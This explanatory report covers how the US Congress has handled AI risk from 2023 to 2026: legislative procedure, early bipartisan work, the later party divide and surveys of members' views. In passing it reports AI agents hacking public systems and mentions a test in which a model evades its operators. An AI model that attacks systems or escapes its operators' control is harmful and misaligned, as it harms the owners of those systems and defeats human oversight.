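# AI Risk and Party Politics in the US Congress: Polarisation, Bipartisan Work and Conservative Responses to Safety Arguments

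## How does Congress make AI law, and what is meant by AI risk?

Artificial intelligence became a regular subject of hearings and bills in the United States Congress in 2023, in the months after OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT. Members have since argued about which of AI's dangers require legislation, how likely the worst of them are, and whether the federal government or the states should write the rules. Answers differ between the two parties and between factions within each.

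Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* described bills waiting in committee in December 2026 on subjects from copyright to kill switches (mandatory ways for people to shut down an AI system in an emergency). Congress had still not passed a general law on the safety of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Some of the reasons are specific to AI, but Congress's ordinary procedures also stop most bills on any subject.

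### How a bill becomes law

Congress consists of the House of Representatives, with 435 voting members who serve two-year terms, and the Senate, with 100 members who serve six-year terms. Both chambers must pass the same text, and the president can then sign or veto it. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* (2025) describes the usual stages and cautions that many bills do not follow them in order.

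Any member can introduce a bill, and sponsors often recruit cosponsors beforehand to show support. In the House, the Speaker, who is the chamber's presiding officer and in practice the leader of its majority party, refers the bill to every committee with jurisdiction over part of it. In the Senate, it usually goes only to the committee responsible for its main subject. AI fits this arrangement poorly because a broad House bill might cover consumer protection, copyright and export controls, which belong to three committees, and each may work only on its own portion.

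After a bill is referred to a committee, the chair, who always belongs to the majority party, decides what happens to it. Committees receive far more bills than they can examine, so the chair picks a few for a hearing, where invited witnesses testify, or a markup, where members amend the bill and vote on sending it to the full chamber. Hearings attract media coverage, but a bill can advance without one. A markup is a better sign that a bill will advance, because committees rarely hold one unless they expect the bill to win the vote. A bill that the chair ignores normally goes no further, however many cosponsors it has.

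Majority leaders in the House also control the floor. They can bring up a bill under "suspension of the rules", which limits debate to 40 minutes, bars amendments and requires the support of two-thirds of those voting. Alternatively, they can ask the Rules Committee, which the Congressional Research Service describes as often an arm of the leadership, to set tailored terms for a bill, which then needs only a simple majority. Leaders can also do nothing. In September 2026 Speaker Mike Johnson, a Louisiana Republican, signalled that the House would take no action on AI before a six-week recess (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*), although several AI bills already had sponsors from both parties.

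The Senate majority leader has weaker tools. He proposes what to bring up, but senators can prolong debate indefinitely (the filibuster), and ending debate takes 60 votes. Mesa explains in *Chuck Schumer's Victory Preserves Democrats' Biggest Obstacle* that 41 senators can block a bill that the other 59 support, because a senator now only has to object rather than stand and speak for hours. Nominations are exempt from the 60-vote rule. Budget reconciliation bills, which deal with spending and taxes, are also exempt and need only 51 votes, but there are strict limits on what they can contain. A safety duty for AI companies would be hard to fit within those limits. Supporters of the 2025 state-law moratorium, a proposal to stop states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years, tried to pass it through reconciliation by tying it to federal money.

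In October 2026 Jeff Merkley, an Oregon Democrat, and Steve Daines, a retiring Montana Republican, released a package that would keep the 60-vote threshold in general but let bipartisan bills pass by a simple majority. The package itself needs 67 votes. The change could help AI legislation more than most, because so much of it has sponsors from both parties.

Once the chambers agree on a text, the president has ten days, excluding Sundays, to sign or veto it. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber and seldom succeeds, so sponsors usually have to accommodate the president before the bill reaches him. Each Congress lasts two years, and bills that have not become law by its end lapse. The current Congress, the 119th, ends in early January 2027. Sponsors of unfinished AI bills will then have to reintroduce them and start again from committee referral.

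Members therefore look for "must-pass" bills, which Congress cannot comfortably let fail, and try to attach measures that would stall alone. ABC News' *Congress returns for crowded lame-duck session* (2026) listed government funding and the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the yearly bill that sets defence policy, among the work due before January. Measures in the NDAA can have little to do with defence. Ripon Advance's *Several Nunn-backed provisions secured in final NDAA* (2025) reports that the previous year's bill included survivor benefits for the families of firefighters who die of job-related cancers, a proposal that had 175 House cosponsors in its own right.

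Advocates disagree about which AI provisions belong in the NDAA. The Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank, asks Congress in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* to write limits on military AI into the NDAA for 2027. Tiahrt (2026), in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, a column on the conservative site Townhall, wants a bill without additions that would harm the AI chip industry. A small group of senior members negotiates the final text, mostly in private, and can drop an addition at the last moment.

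### What staff do

Members of Congress do little of the drafting themselves. A legislative assistant in a member's own office typically covers several subjects, which may include AI, while committee staff specialise and work for either the chair or the ranking member, who is the senior member of the minority party. Staff turn a member's idea into a proposal, then take it to the nonpartisan attorneys in their chamber's Office of the Legislative Counsel, who put it into statutory language. Staff also write hearing questions, advise on which bills to cosponsor, and gather views on a proposal through informal briefings.

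Staff also take most of the meetings with outsiders, including AI companies, advocacy groups and universities. A warning about AI therefore tends to reach a member through an aide, as a memo or a few sentences between votes, after the aide has judged whether it is credible and whether the member can use it. An account of what Congress thinks about AI has to cover the views of these unelected staff as well as those of members.

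### Who holds power, and what changes in January 2027

In early December 2026 Republicans hold the White House and both chambers of Congress. The House Press Gallery's *Party Breakdown* lists 218 Republicans, 214 Democrats, one independent and two vacancies, both from resignations in April 2026. In the Senate, Republicans went into the November election with 53 seats to 47 (Stevenson, *Sherrod Brown Beats Jon Husted, boosting Democrats' Senate chances*, 2026), and Vice President JD Vance can break a tie. That margin may shrink to 52 to 48 before the new Congress meets, because Brown, a Democrat who won a special election in Ohio, could take his seat about two weeks early (Marietta Times, *Ohio's US Senator-elect Sherrod Brown could get an early start in Washington*, 2026).

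Democrats won both chambers in the election of 3 November. Commander's *Democrats flip House seat, expand largest majority in over 30 years* (2026) reports that the next House will have 260 Democrats and 173 Republicans after a recount in Minnesota, with two Louisiana seats going to runoffs on 12 December. NJTODAY.NEWS's *Democrats to take control of the Senate in January* (2026) gives the Democrats a 56 to 44 Senate majority. This matches Mesa's count of nine Republican-held seats that changed hands, added to the 47 seats the party started with, including independents who sit with the Democrats.

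On 1 December, Senate Democrats chose Chuck Schumer of New York as majority leader for the next Congress, after a challenge from the party's left flank (CBS News, *Schumer elected Senate majority leader, defeating progressive challenge from Van Hollen*). He will replace John Thune, a South Dakota Republican. House Democrats have nominated Hakeem Jeffries, also of New York, for Speaker, and the floor vote is on 3 January (Solender, 2026, *House Democrats formally nominate Hakeem Jeffries for speaker*).

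Democrats mostly gain the power to schedule legislation. They will chair every committee, choose which AI bills get a hearing or a markup, and decide what reaches the House floor. In the Senate, they will still be four votes short of the 60 needed to end a filibuster. They could abolish the filibuster by a simple majority (the "nuclear option"), but Schumer has not committed either way. Donald Trump also keeps his veto until January 2029, so an AI law in 2027 or 2028 will need either his consent or enough Republican votes to override him. If every member voted, an override would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, which means a united Democratic side would need roughly 30 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators.

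### What lawmakers mean by AI risk

The phrase "AI risk" covers dangers that have little in common. Some are present harms with identifiable victims, such as children whom a chatbot encourages to hurt themselves, workers who lose jobs to automation, and people whose private data a company collects or whose faces appear in deepfakes (realistic fake images, recordings or videos). Catastrophic AI risk is the chance that advanced AI causes mass harm. That harm can come from misuse, as when a terrorist uses a model to help design a pathogen, or from loss of control, when people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down an AI system. Worries about loss of control often centre on superintelligence, AI that far surpasses humans at nearly all mental tasks.

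Some events fit more than one of these categories. In September 2026, Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, wrote to congressional leaders about "rogue AI agent swarms hacking into public websites and systems". Agents are AI systems that carry out tasks on their own. The break-ins had already happened, so they were a present harm, but the senators also wrote that the attacks removed any remaining doubt about the havoc such agents could wreak on the country's computer infrastructure. They urged Congress not to put off legislating on frontier AI risks much longer.

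Politicians who take one AI danger seriously may dismiss or leave out another. In May 2025 Trump signed the Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including deepfakes, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a victim's request. In September 2026 he wrote that the idea of AI taking over the world and destroying humanity was a "HOAX". In April 2024 a bipartisan group of four senators, including Mitt Romney of Utah, published a framework for extreme AI risks. It covered biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear threats but not jobs, children or deepfakes. Leaving a danger out of a proposal is weaker evidence of indifference than calling it a hoax, but the framework still offered nothing to an aide working on chatbots and teenagers. Separate bills address loss of control. A kill-switch requirement, for example, responds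 to the fear that people could not stop an AI system, but it would not help a worker whom the system replaced.

### Disputes about the danger and disputes about the remedy

In his post, Trump disputes the size of the risk. Johnson argued that month that Congress should "not smother American innovation" with overly burdensome rules, a view a person can hold while believing that the danger is real. The strongest version of this argument is that if American companies slow down and Chinese ones do not, the world gets the dangerous systems anyway, from a less trustworthy source.

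People who agree that the danger is grave also differ over how to address it. Bernie Sanders, the Vermont independent, wants to pause the development of more advanced AI and ban superintelligence. George Whitesides, a California Democrat who is helping to found a House caucus on AI safety, rejects what he calls the "false choice" between doing nothing and banning AI, and favours targeted rules. Thomas Massie, an outgoing Kentucky Republican, doubts that Congress can regulate AI at all. In a post on X reported by Newsweek, he argued that technology executives write the laws that regulate them and finance the politicians who vote on those laws.

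Another question is whether the federal government or the states should regulate AI. Preemption means that a federal law or clause overrides state laws on the same subject. Kelley (2026), in *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*, describes a bipartisan House proposal from June 2026 that pairs a national framework with a three-year override of state AI laws. Two members can agree on how dangerous AI is, and even that federal rules are needed, yet vote differently on the override.

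The distinction matters for persuasion. A test in which a model evades its operators might persuade someone who doubts that loss of control is possible, but it gives Massie no new reason to trust Congress with the problem.

### Polarisation, and how messages reach people

Polarisation can refer to politicians or to voters. Elite polarisation is growing distance between the positions of the parties' politicians, as shown by votes, cosponsorships and public statements. Voter polarisation is growing distance between the parties' voters, which researchers track with surveys. Politicians can move apart on a question while their voters still agree on it. Both terms describe a change over time, so a gap between the parties in a single month does not establish polarisation.

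A divide can spread from politicians to voters through party cues, in which a trusted party leader signals to supporters which position to take. Trump's September post has the form of a party cue because it grouped fear of AI with the Russia investigation and his two impeachments, disputes in which Republican voters already know their party's side.

A frame is the aspect of an issue that a message puts first, such as national security, children, jobs or extinction. Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, compares AI to nuclear technology, which the country learned to limit. Hawley and Blumenthal start with the threat of attacks on computer networks. Whitesides and his cofounders included "innovation" alongside "safety" in the name of their caucus.

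Salience is how much an issue affects voters' or lawmakers' decisions, whatever their opinion on it. Sanders told CNN that AI had become a major campaign issue nationwide in the midterms. The explanations Commander collected for the Republican defeat were the war in Iran and the price of petrol and groceries. Both accounts could be accurate, because a voter can want strict rules for AI companies and still choose a senator based on food prices.

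## How did a shared approach to AI become a party divide?

For most of 2023 and 2024, Democrats and Republicans in Congress worked on AI together. They ran hearings jointly, and their leaders appointed members of both parties to plan legislation. By the summer of 2026, a member's party was a fairly good predictor of their views on AI rules. The change was uneven, and the parties moved somewhat closer again in 2026. The people who took part give different explanations for the change.

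### What the parties did together

Blumenthal chaired a Senate Judiciary subcommittee on privacy and technology, and Hawley was its ranking member. In May 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told them that the government should license the most capable AI models. In July they heard warnings about catastrophic AI risk from Dario Amodei, who runs the rival company Anthropic, and from the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell.

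On 8 September 2023 the two senators published a framework for an AI law. WIRED's *Senators Want ChatGPT-Level AI to Require a Government License* (2023) reported that companies would have needed a licence from a new federal body to work on models like GPT-4, then OpenAI's best. To get one, a company would have had to test its models for potential harm before deployment and disclose failures after launch. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, lists the framework's other aims as legal accountability for harms, national security, transparency, and protection for consumers and children. Blumenthal called it "the first tough, comprehensive legislative blueprint for real, enforceable AI protections", according to Inside Privacy's *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation* (2023). He hoped to finish a detailed proposal by the end of that year, but Congress never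 passed one.

Schumer, then majority leader, ran a larger effort with two Republicans, Mike Rounds of South Dakota and Todd Young of Indiana, and a fellow Democrat, Martin Heinrich of New Mexico. The four hosted nine "AI Insight Forums" with outside experts in the autumn of 2023. Senators also received their first classified briefing devoted solely to AI (Miller, Lennett and Hendrix, 2024, *US Senate AI Working Group Releases Policy Roadmap*). The group's roadmap, released in May 2024, recommended at least $32 billion a year for AI research outside defence, according to Indiana University's *Federal Update* (2024). IBM's chief executive praised the roadmap, but most reactions were hostile, according to Miller and Hendrix (2024) in *US Senate AI Report Meets Mostly Disappointment, Condemnation*.

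Republicans also backed a federal office with "safety" in its name. In November 2023 the Biden administration announced the US AI Safety Institute, within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), to test advanced models. In February 2024 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Haley Stevens, a Michigan Democrat, asked for another $10 million for it. Two more House Republicans signed the request (Office of Haley Stevens, *Stevens and Obernolte Request Additional $10 Million to Secure U.S. AI Leadership*, 2024), and Young and Rounds helped lead a matching letter in the Senate. Later that year the House Science Committee, under a Republican chair, approved nine AI bills, including one that would have set up a centre to research and evaluate the safety of AI systems (Tech Policy Press, *Nine AI Bills Pass US House Science, Space and Technology Committee*).

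The House's main bipartisan project was a task force of 12 Republicans and 12 Democrats, led by Obernolte and Ted Lieu, a California Democrat. It met 25 times in 2024 and published its report that December. Anusha Mathur of NOTUS, a Washington news outlet, wrote that the report had 253 pages and 85 recommendations, though Obernolte has since said there were 89. Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat on the task force, told her that all 24 members signed on to the ideas and that "there was a real bipartisan push to do something". In *House Bipartisan Task Force on Artificial Intelligence Delivers Report* (2024), published by his office, Jeffries welcomed the report as "serious, sober and substantive" and thanked Johnson for his partnership.

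In Ripon Society's *Obernolte, Bera Discuss Future of AI, Bipartisan Task Force* (2025), Obernolte described the report as a checklist for future Congresses. Its central recommendation was to let existing regulators handle AI in their own fields. He reasoned that risk depends on use, since software too dangerous for a medical device might be harmless in a video game.

The members who worked together in these years agreed that AI needed attention and that the federal government should pay for research and testing. They had not agreed on whether to place binding duties on the companies that build frontier models, for example through the licensing body that Hawley and Blumenthal wanted. Neither chamber held a floor vote that would have forced them to choose, so some of the later divide may already have existed without being visible.

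### The turn, from Biden's order to the Action Plan

President Joe Biden signed his main order on AI, *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023), on 30 October 2023. It required companies training the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government and told agencies to guard against discrimination by algorithms. Trump, then a candidate, promised that December to cancel the order and to ban the use of AI to censor Americans. The Republican platform of July 2024 repeated the promise to repeal the order, on the grounds that it hindered innovation and imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas" on the technology.

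Joint work in Congress continued, but with signs of strain. *Making a conservative case for alignment*, a November 2024 post by staff of AE Studio, a company that was briefing Republican offices on AI risk, cited a letter asking OpenAI about its safety procedures. Five Democrats and no Republicans had signed it. The staff suspected that a similar letter would have drawn signatures from both parties six to eight months earlier. This was a guess, but the Republican requests for safety institute funding in February give it some support.

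Trump repealed Biden's order within hours of taking office on 20 January 2025. Three weeks later, at an international AI summit in Paris, Vance said he had come to talk about AI opportunity rather than AI safety, and that the future would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". He also warned that when a dominant company requests safety rules, governments should ask whether they would protect the public or the company. In June the administration renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Announcing the change, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that censorship and regulation had for too long operated "under the guise of national security".

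The White House's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, aims to speed up innovation, build infrastructure such as data centres, and lead other countries on AI. It kept testing, giving CAISI the job of evaluating frontier models for security risks. Members assessed the plan differently at a House hearing in January 2026 (Lima-Strong, 2026). Obernolte, who chaired the hearing, said many of the task force's recommendations matched the plan, including those on computing power for researchers, AI education in schools, and work on evaluating models. Zoe Lofgren, a California Democrat who had signed the 2024 letter with him, said the plan dealt only minimally with AI's risks. She also objected to Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws.

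The parts of the task force's programme that funded research or built technical expertise carried over fairly well into a Republican administration. But the administration did not share Democrats' interest in adding protections, and was trying to remove some that states had already passed.

Republican leaders declined to renew the task force, and *The Hill Republican who could get a deal on AI* (2026) reported that its recommendations had been almost entirely ignored. Four technology industry representatives, speaking anonymously, said that party leaders had mostly kept Obernolte out of high-level talks, and a senior Democratic aide called him "sort of sidelined". Obernolte's spokesman disputed this, saying he was fully engaged with party leaders and the administration. Democrats set up their own commission under Lieu and two colleagues, so by early 2026 the House's AI planning group had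 members from only one party. In June, after cataloguing members' statements and bills, Mathur found that views on AI in Congress now largely followed party lines.

### Movement back in 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model so good at finding flaws in software that the company gave access only to selected partners. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, the outgoing chair of the Federal Reserve, called in the heads of Wall Street banks to warn them about it.

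*Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (Office of Dave Min, 2026) describes a roundtable on AI that a House Oversight subcommittee held on 16 April. Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican and former Navy SEAL, asked the panel whether anyone believed "we might be simultaneously engineering our own destruction". Dave Min, a California Democrat, feared "a revolution on our hands" if Congress did not prepare for AI's effects. Maxwell Frost, a Florida Democrat, had no faith that Congress would write sensible rules in time.

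Other members had narrower worries. William Timmons, a South Carolina Republican, asked about pornographic fakes, while John McGuire, a Virginia Republican, feared that a model might refuse on moral grounds to let American forces use lethal action. McGuire's worry is nearly the opposite of most safety advocates' concerns, since he wanted models to have fewer moral constraints. Eric Burlison, a Missouri Republican, was mostly delighted and compared one company's automated factories to Star Trek. Members of both parties expressed fears about AI that day, but their fears differed, and the roundtable did not require them to vote.

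The White House was changing its position at about the same time. On 5 May, CAISI announced voluntary agreements to examine several leading developers' models before release, according to a client briefing by the accounting firm EY. Officials also drafted an executive order on the subject, and some of them compared the planned oversight to an "FDA for AI", referring to the agency that approves medicines, according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*. Trump was due to sign the order on 21 May in front of technology executives. He called off the ceremony, telling reporters that he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China (O'Brien, 2026, *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting*).

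President Trump signed a revised order without ceremony on 2 June. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), requires agencies to build a classified process for measuring how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may voluntarily give the government access to those models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. Under one clause, the order cannot be read as authorising any compulsory licence or approval. The earlier draft set the review period at 90 days, according to a law firm's summary, Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*.

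Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat and vice chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, welcomed the policy but said the administration had "belatedly discovered the need to redo something it hastily dismantled". The comparison is partly fair, because Trump had returned to the idea that the government should examine powerful models before their release. But his review is voluntary and measures only cyber capability, whereas Biden's order required companies to report their tests and also covered biological and other dangers. Details of Trump's review were also slow to become public. LaCasse (2026), in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, reported that the White House described the framework to a handful of companies in August without publishing the details.

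Over the summer, members of Congress acted on AI both across party lines and within their own parties. In June, Republicans on the House Energy and Commerce Committee asked the FBI whether China was behind public hostility to AI, as Gizmodo's *Republicans Claim Anti-Data Center Movement Is a Chinese Psy-Op* (2026) reported. In July, Obernolte and two other Republicans joined three Democrats in sponsoring a bill on oversight of frontier models, which his office announced in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). In August, after AI models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta carried out a series of hacks, House Democrats wrote a letter asking for a hearing with the heads of the companies, according to Gizmodo's *House Democrats Want Tech CEOs to Testify Under Oath*.

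### The president and the industry

Magaziner, a Rhode Island Democrat who entered the House in 2023, blames Trump for the change. He told Mathur that the president's hands-off approach at the start of his term "really set things back in Congress". Vince Fong, a California Republican, also sees Trump as central but approves of the result, calling him the strongest voice for American leadership in AI.

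The history of the House task force supports them. Republicans held the House before and after the 2024 election, Johnson was Speaker throughout, and Obernolte was available to continue the work. The biggest change between the report's publication in December 2024 and its neglect in 2025 was in the White House. A senior Republican aide gave much the same reason, calling the report "somewhat outdated now that we have a new administration". The Senate's history is harder to interpret because control of the chamber also changed in January 2025. Schumer lost the power to schedule bills, and Ted Cruz of Texas, a critic of AI regulation, took over the Commerce Committee.

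But Trump's position does not explain everything Republicans did. Hawley kept pressing for strict rules, and nearly every Republican senator voted in July 2025 to strip the state-law moratorium from a bill that Trump wanted. Some House leaders were also more opposed to regulation than Trump was in public. Trump had asked Congress for a national AI framework by early 2026, yet Steve Scalise of Louisiana, the House majority leader, said in January that America would keep its edge "by innovating — not by regulating". Trump's June order does not explain Obernolte's July bill either, since Obernolte had been working on safety checks for advanced models months earlier.

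A second explanation is that the AI industry moved towards the Republicans, and that this pushed both parties away from their shared approach. Magaziner remembers technology companies as relatively helpful in 2023, when Altman was calling for AI licensing. In July 2024 the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who had attacked Biden's AI policy, endorsed Trump, and the following January the heads of several large technology companies attended his inauguration. Brian Chen of Data & Society, a research institute, told Mathur that this visible support makes the companies easy enemies for Democrats.

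The clearest evidence of industry influence comes from May 2026. In *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*, a report in the conservative Daily Signal, Mitchell (2026) wrote that Trump reportedly changed his mind about signing the order after calls from David Sacks, his former AI adviser, and other technology leaders. The review period then fell by two-thirds.

But the industry did not always want what Republican leaders wanted. By February 2026, senior AI lobbyists supported Obernolte's proposed compromise, under which Congress would override state laws and create federal safety checks. They complained that House leaders would not take it up. Those leaders were closer to some venture capitalists and White House officials, who wanted as little regulation as possible. The industry also gives money to both parties. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution,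 a think tank, said the large sums AI interests were spending on the 2026 elections gave Democrats a reason to be cautious. The industry clearly influenced particular decisions, but it was not pushing for a party divide, and its lobbyists needed Democratic votes to get a law.

### The word "safety" and the effective altruists

Many Republicans came to associate "AI safety" with policing speech. In the Biden years, officials and advocates used the term for work on bias, fairness and misinformation as well as tests for dangerous capabilities. Senate Democrats' *Majority Leader Schumer Statement After Convening Committee Chairs* lists measures to "curb harmful bias" among the aims Schumer gave Senate committee chairs in 2024. Cruz set out the objection in 2025 when he opened an inquiry into the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit that had used federal grants to promote Biden's AI policies.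 In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Investigates AI Nonprofit for Potential Misuse of Taxpayer Funds*, he wrote that the AI Safety Institute's consortium had asked members to promote "fairness", and that the real aim was a regulatory framework for policing speech the left found objectionable.

This explanation fits the early dates better than the industry's alignment does. Trump linked Biden's order to censorship in December 2023, more than a year before the executives came to his inauguration. It also helps explain why the AI Safety Institute was renamed even though it went on testing models. AE Studio's staff blamed both sides for the confusion. In their view, the left had mixed up extinction with bias, and the right was at risk of dismissing all safety work as "woke AI". Even in June 2026, when the White House was asking companies to submit models for review, it said it would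 not oversee all new models because that would have "chilling effects on free speech and innovation".

There are two reasons not to give this explanation too much weight. First, five Republicans asked for more money for the AI Safety Institute in February 2024, when the institute already had that name and Biden's order was in force, so the association was not yet strong enough to put them off. Second, Cruz also objected to the cost of compliance and the effect on growth, and a senator who dislikes regulation in general would probably have opposed Biden's order even if it had never mentioned discrimination. The association gave Republicans a reason to distrust safety work in particular, in addition to an older suspicion of regulation.

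The last of the four explanations concerns effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time. Many of its members think advanced AI could cause a global catastrophe. Bordelon (2023) reported in *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* that Open Philanthropy, a funder close to the movement, was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Most of the money came from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Critics feared that the fellows would steer Congress towards distant dangers and away from rules that would constrain AI companies now. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who had advised the Biden White House, asked what claims of catastrophe were based on and how likely they were. A commenter in *Politico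 article on Open Phil Horizon fellowship and EA*, a discussion on the movement's forum, replied that effective altruists had written at great length about both questions.

In 2023 this complaint was bipartisan. That December, Republicans and Democrats on the House Science Committee wrote to NIST about a planned AI safety partnership with the RAND Corporation, a think tank with ties to the movement. *Congress warns science agency over AI grant to tech-linked think tank* reported that they objected to the lack of a competitive process and to the quality of outside safety research. According to Politico's *DC vs. Silicon Valley*, staff funded by Open Philanthropy worked in the offices of all three senators Schumer had enlisted for his AI group, two of them Republicans.

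Conservative scrutiny grew later. In late 2025, the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* examined the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which places the fellows. The institute received its first $2.9 million from Open Philanthropy. One fellow worked for Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican who introduced a bill to give American buyers priority over foreign buyers for advanced chips, although the article did not establish that the fellow had shaped the bill. Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, called such placements a conflict of interest. Horizon replied that it takes no policy positions, does not screen fellows for ideology, and lets the host office direct their work. A person close to the institute said some fellows had publicly criticised predictions of an AI apocalypse.

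According to the same article, nine Horizon fellows were in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones. If distrust of effective altruism had driven Republicans away from AI safety, fewer of their offices would presumably have taken the fellows. The timing doesn't fit either, because the worst publicity came in late 2023, while the parties were still working together. The issue has probably helped existing opponents of regulation more than it has created new ones. By July 2026 the suspicion had widened, and Rep. Gooden, a Texas Republican, wrote to the Justice Department asking it to look into foreign money behind AI advocacy groups (Office of Rep. Gooden, 2026).

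### Obernolte's explanation

Obernolte's own explanation for the delay in the joint work is less partisan than any of these. In February 2025 he was asking House leaders to turn the task force into a select committee, a special panel that could start AI bills across the many committees with a claim to the subject. He told Axios (2025) that existing committees were resisting because they felt "we want to steal their jurisdiction away", which he denied wanting to do. Ami Bera, a California Democrat on the task force, said members of both parties had unanimously wanted such a panel.

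Rivalry between committees better explains why the report's recommendations stalled than why the parties' views moved apart. The rivalry also persists when the majority changes. House Democrats began planning their own AI select committee before the 2026 election, and LaCasse noted that they might struggle to win over Democrats on the committees that already oversee AI. Obernolte has also been candid about his own party leaders' position. He said in early 2026 that if Congress overrides state laws without writing federal rules, "essentially you're saying that there's no regulation", and he did not blame people for being uncomfortable with that.

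## How far apart are members of Congress and their staff?

Members of Congress seldom answer surveys about AI, so most estimates of how far apart the parties are rely on members' public statements. Democrats clearly want more regulation than Republicans, but the parties differ much less in the share of members who expect AI to reach human-level ability. Congressional aides do answer surveys, and on some questions Democratic and Republican aides look closer together than the members they work for, but those surveys are small or poorly documented.

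### Views on AI and its regulation

For the database that NOTUS published in June 2026, Mathur collected public statements and bills from 256 senators and representatives, slightly less than half of Congress. She sorted each member as generally critical of AI, generally positive or mixed. Members usually counted as critical if they had sponsored a bill to add safeguards or made a sceptical statement, such as a warning about AI and privacy from Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat. They usually counted as positive if they had argued for deregulation to advance AI. Mathur gave the example of Mike Lee, a Utah Republican who wanted to reform permit rules so that AI infrastructure could expand.

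Mathur found that nearly 70% of the Republicans (about 80) were positive and fewer than 15% (at most 17) were critical. Among Democrats, nearly 60% (also about 80) were critical and fewer than 15% (at most 20) were positive. Her breakdown of 134 Democrats, 118 Republicans and three independents adds up to 255 rather than 256, but the error is too small to affect the percentages.

Mathur also emailed members to ask whether they agreed with their labels. Ten gave interviews and 38 sent statements. Press staff for Democrats objected that "critical" was too simple a label for their bosses' nuanced views, and she moved about a dozen Democrats to "mixed". Twelve out of 134 is nine percentage points, so the critical share had been close to 69% before she made the changes, almost the same as the positive share among Republicans.

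Min was one of the Democrats whose classification changed. Mathur had first classed him as critical because of his warning about a revolution, but his office sent a statement that praised AI's "tremendous innovation" before turning to safety and jobs. Only one Democrat in the positive group objected. The only Republican request came from an aide who wanted their boss moved from mixed to very positive.

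The first sorting may have been too crude, since a member can fear mass unemployment and still be excited about AI in medicine. Or the offices may have been protecting their members' image with donors and business. Mathur saw that some Democrats were uncomfortable looking wholly anti-AI, and the lopsided pattern of complaints supports her. But a Democrat whose staff ignored the email kept the original label, so the final figure of nearly 60% mixes Mathur's judgement of some members with other members' descriptions of themselves.

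More seriously, the scale combines opinions of AI with opinions of regulation. Republicans tend to favour lighter regulation of most industries. If support for deregulation counts as a positive view of AI, the parties will look far apart even if they agree about its dangers. Tom McClintock, a California Republican, told Mathur that AI could bring a "quantum leap in the quality of life" and that less government involvement would be better. Someone could want less government involvement without sharing his optimism about AI. None of the Republicans she interviewed opposed all regulation.

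The database also contains little about catastrophic AI risk. Greg Landsman, an Ohio Democrat, complained to Mathur about present harms: concentrated wealth, the cost of data centres, and chatbots that say dangerous things to children.

Party averages also hide factions. The Center for Data Innovation's *Congress Has Two Very Different Bipartisan Paths on AI* (2026), by Daniel Castro, describes two possible alliances. In one, progressive Democrats and populist Republicans would seek to curb large technology companies and slow AI development. In the other, "pragmatic" members of both parties would promote American leadership and faster adoption. "Pragmatic" is a flattering label, and Castro's think tank generally favours adoption. On Mathur's numbers, the first alliance would have many more Democrats than Republicans. At least a quarter of the Democrats she classified were mixed, and either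 alliance would probably need some of them.

In November 2025 the Congressional Progressive Caucus (2025), a group of left-wing Democrats, announced that it had surveyed its members and found that a super-majority opposed using the annual defence bill (the NDAA) to override or suspend state AI laws. Its statement cited faulty facial recognition, deepfakes and chatbots that had encouraged suicidal teenagers. The survey is better evidence than a tweet of how members would act, but it covers only one faction and one legislative tactic. Some of those members might also have objected to putting any AI law in a defence bill.

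### Beliefs about how far AI will go

Roe (2026), in *What Washington Says About AGI*, instead asked which members of Congress took seriously the prospect of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across most mental tasks. Roe published the results in January on LessWrong, a forum where many readers worry about AI causing human extinction.

Roe used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 to search the web for every member's statements on AI, then used OpenAI's GPT-4o to score each member on how seriously they took AGI, how much they worried about a risk to humanity, and how far competition with China drove their position. On the China scale, 0 meant that a member did not mention China or think it relevant, 50 meant that it was one motive among others, and 100 meant that it was the only one. Roe plotted the scores against ratings of members' ideology from GovTrack,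 a website that follows Congress.

Claude found no substantial quotes about AI from 151 members, more than a quarter of Congress, and Roe left them out. Among the rest, Roe saw no obvious party split on taking AGI seriously. The scores for worry about humanity looked mostly like noise, though Democrats had most of the highest scores. Most members brought up China when they discussed AI, and the most conservative were more likely than the most progressive to talk only about China.

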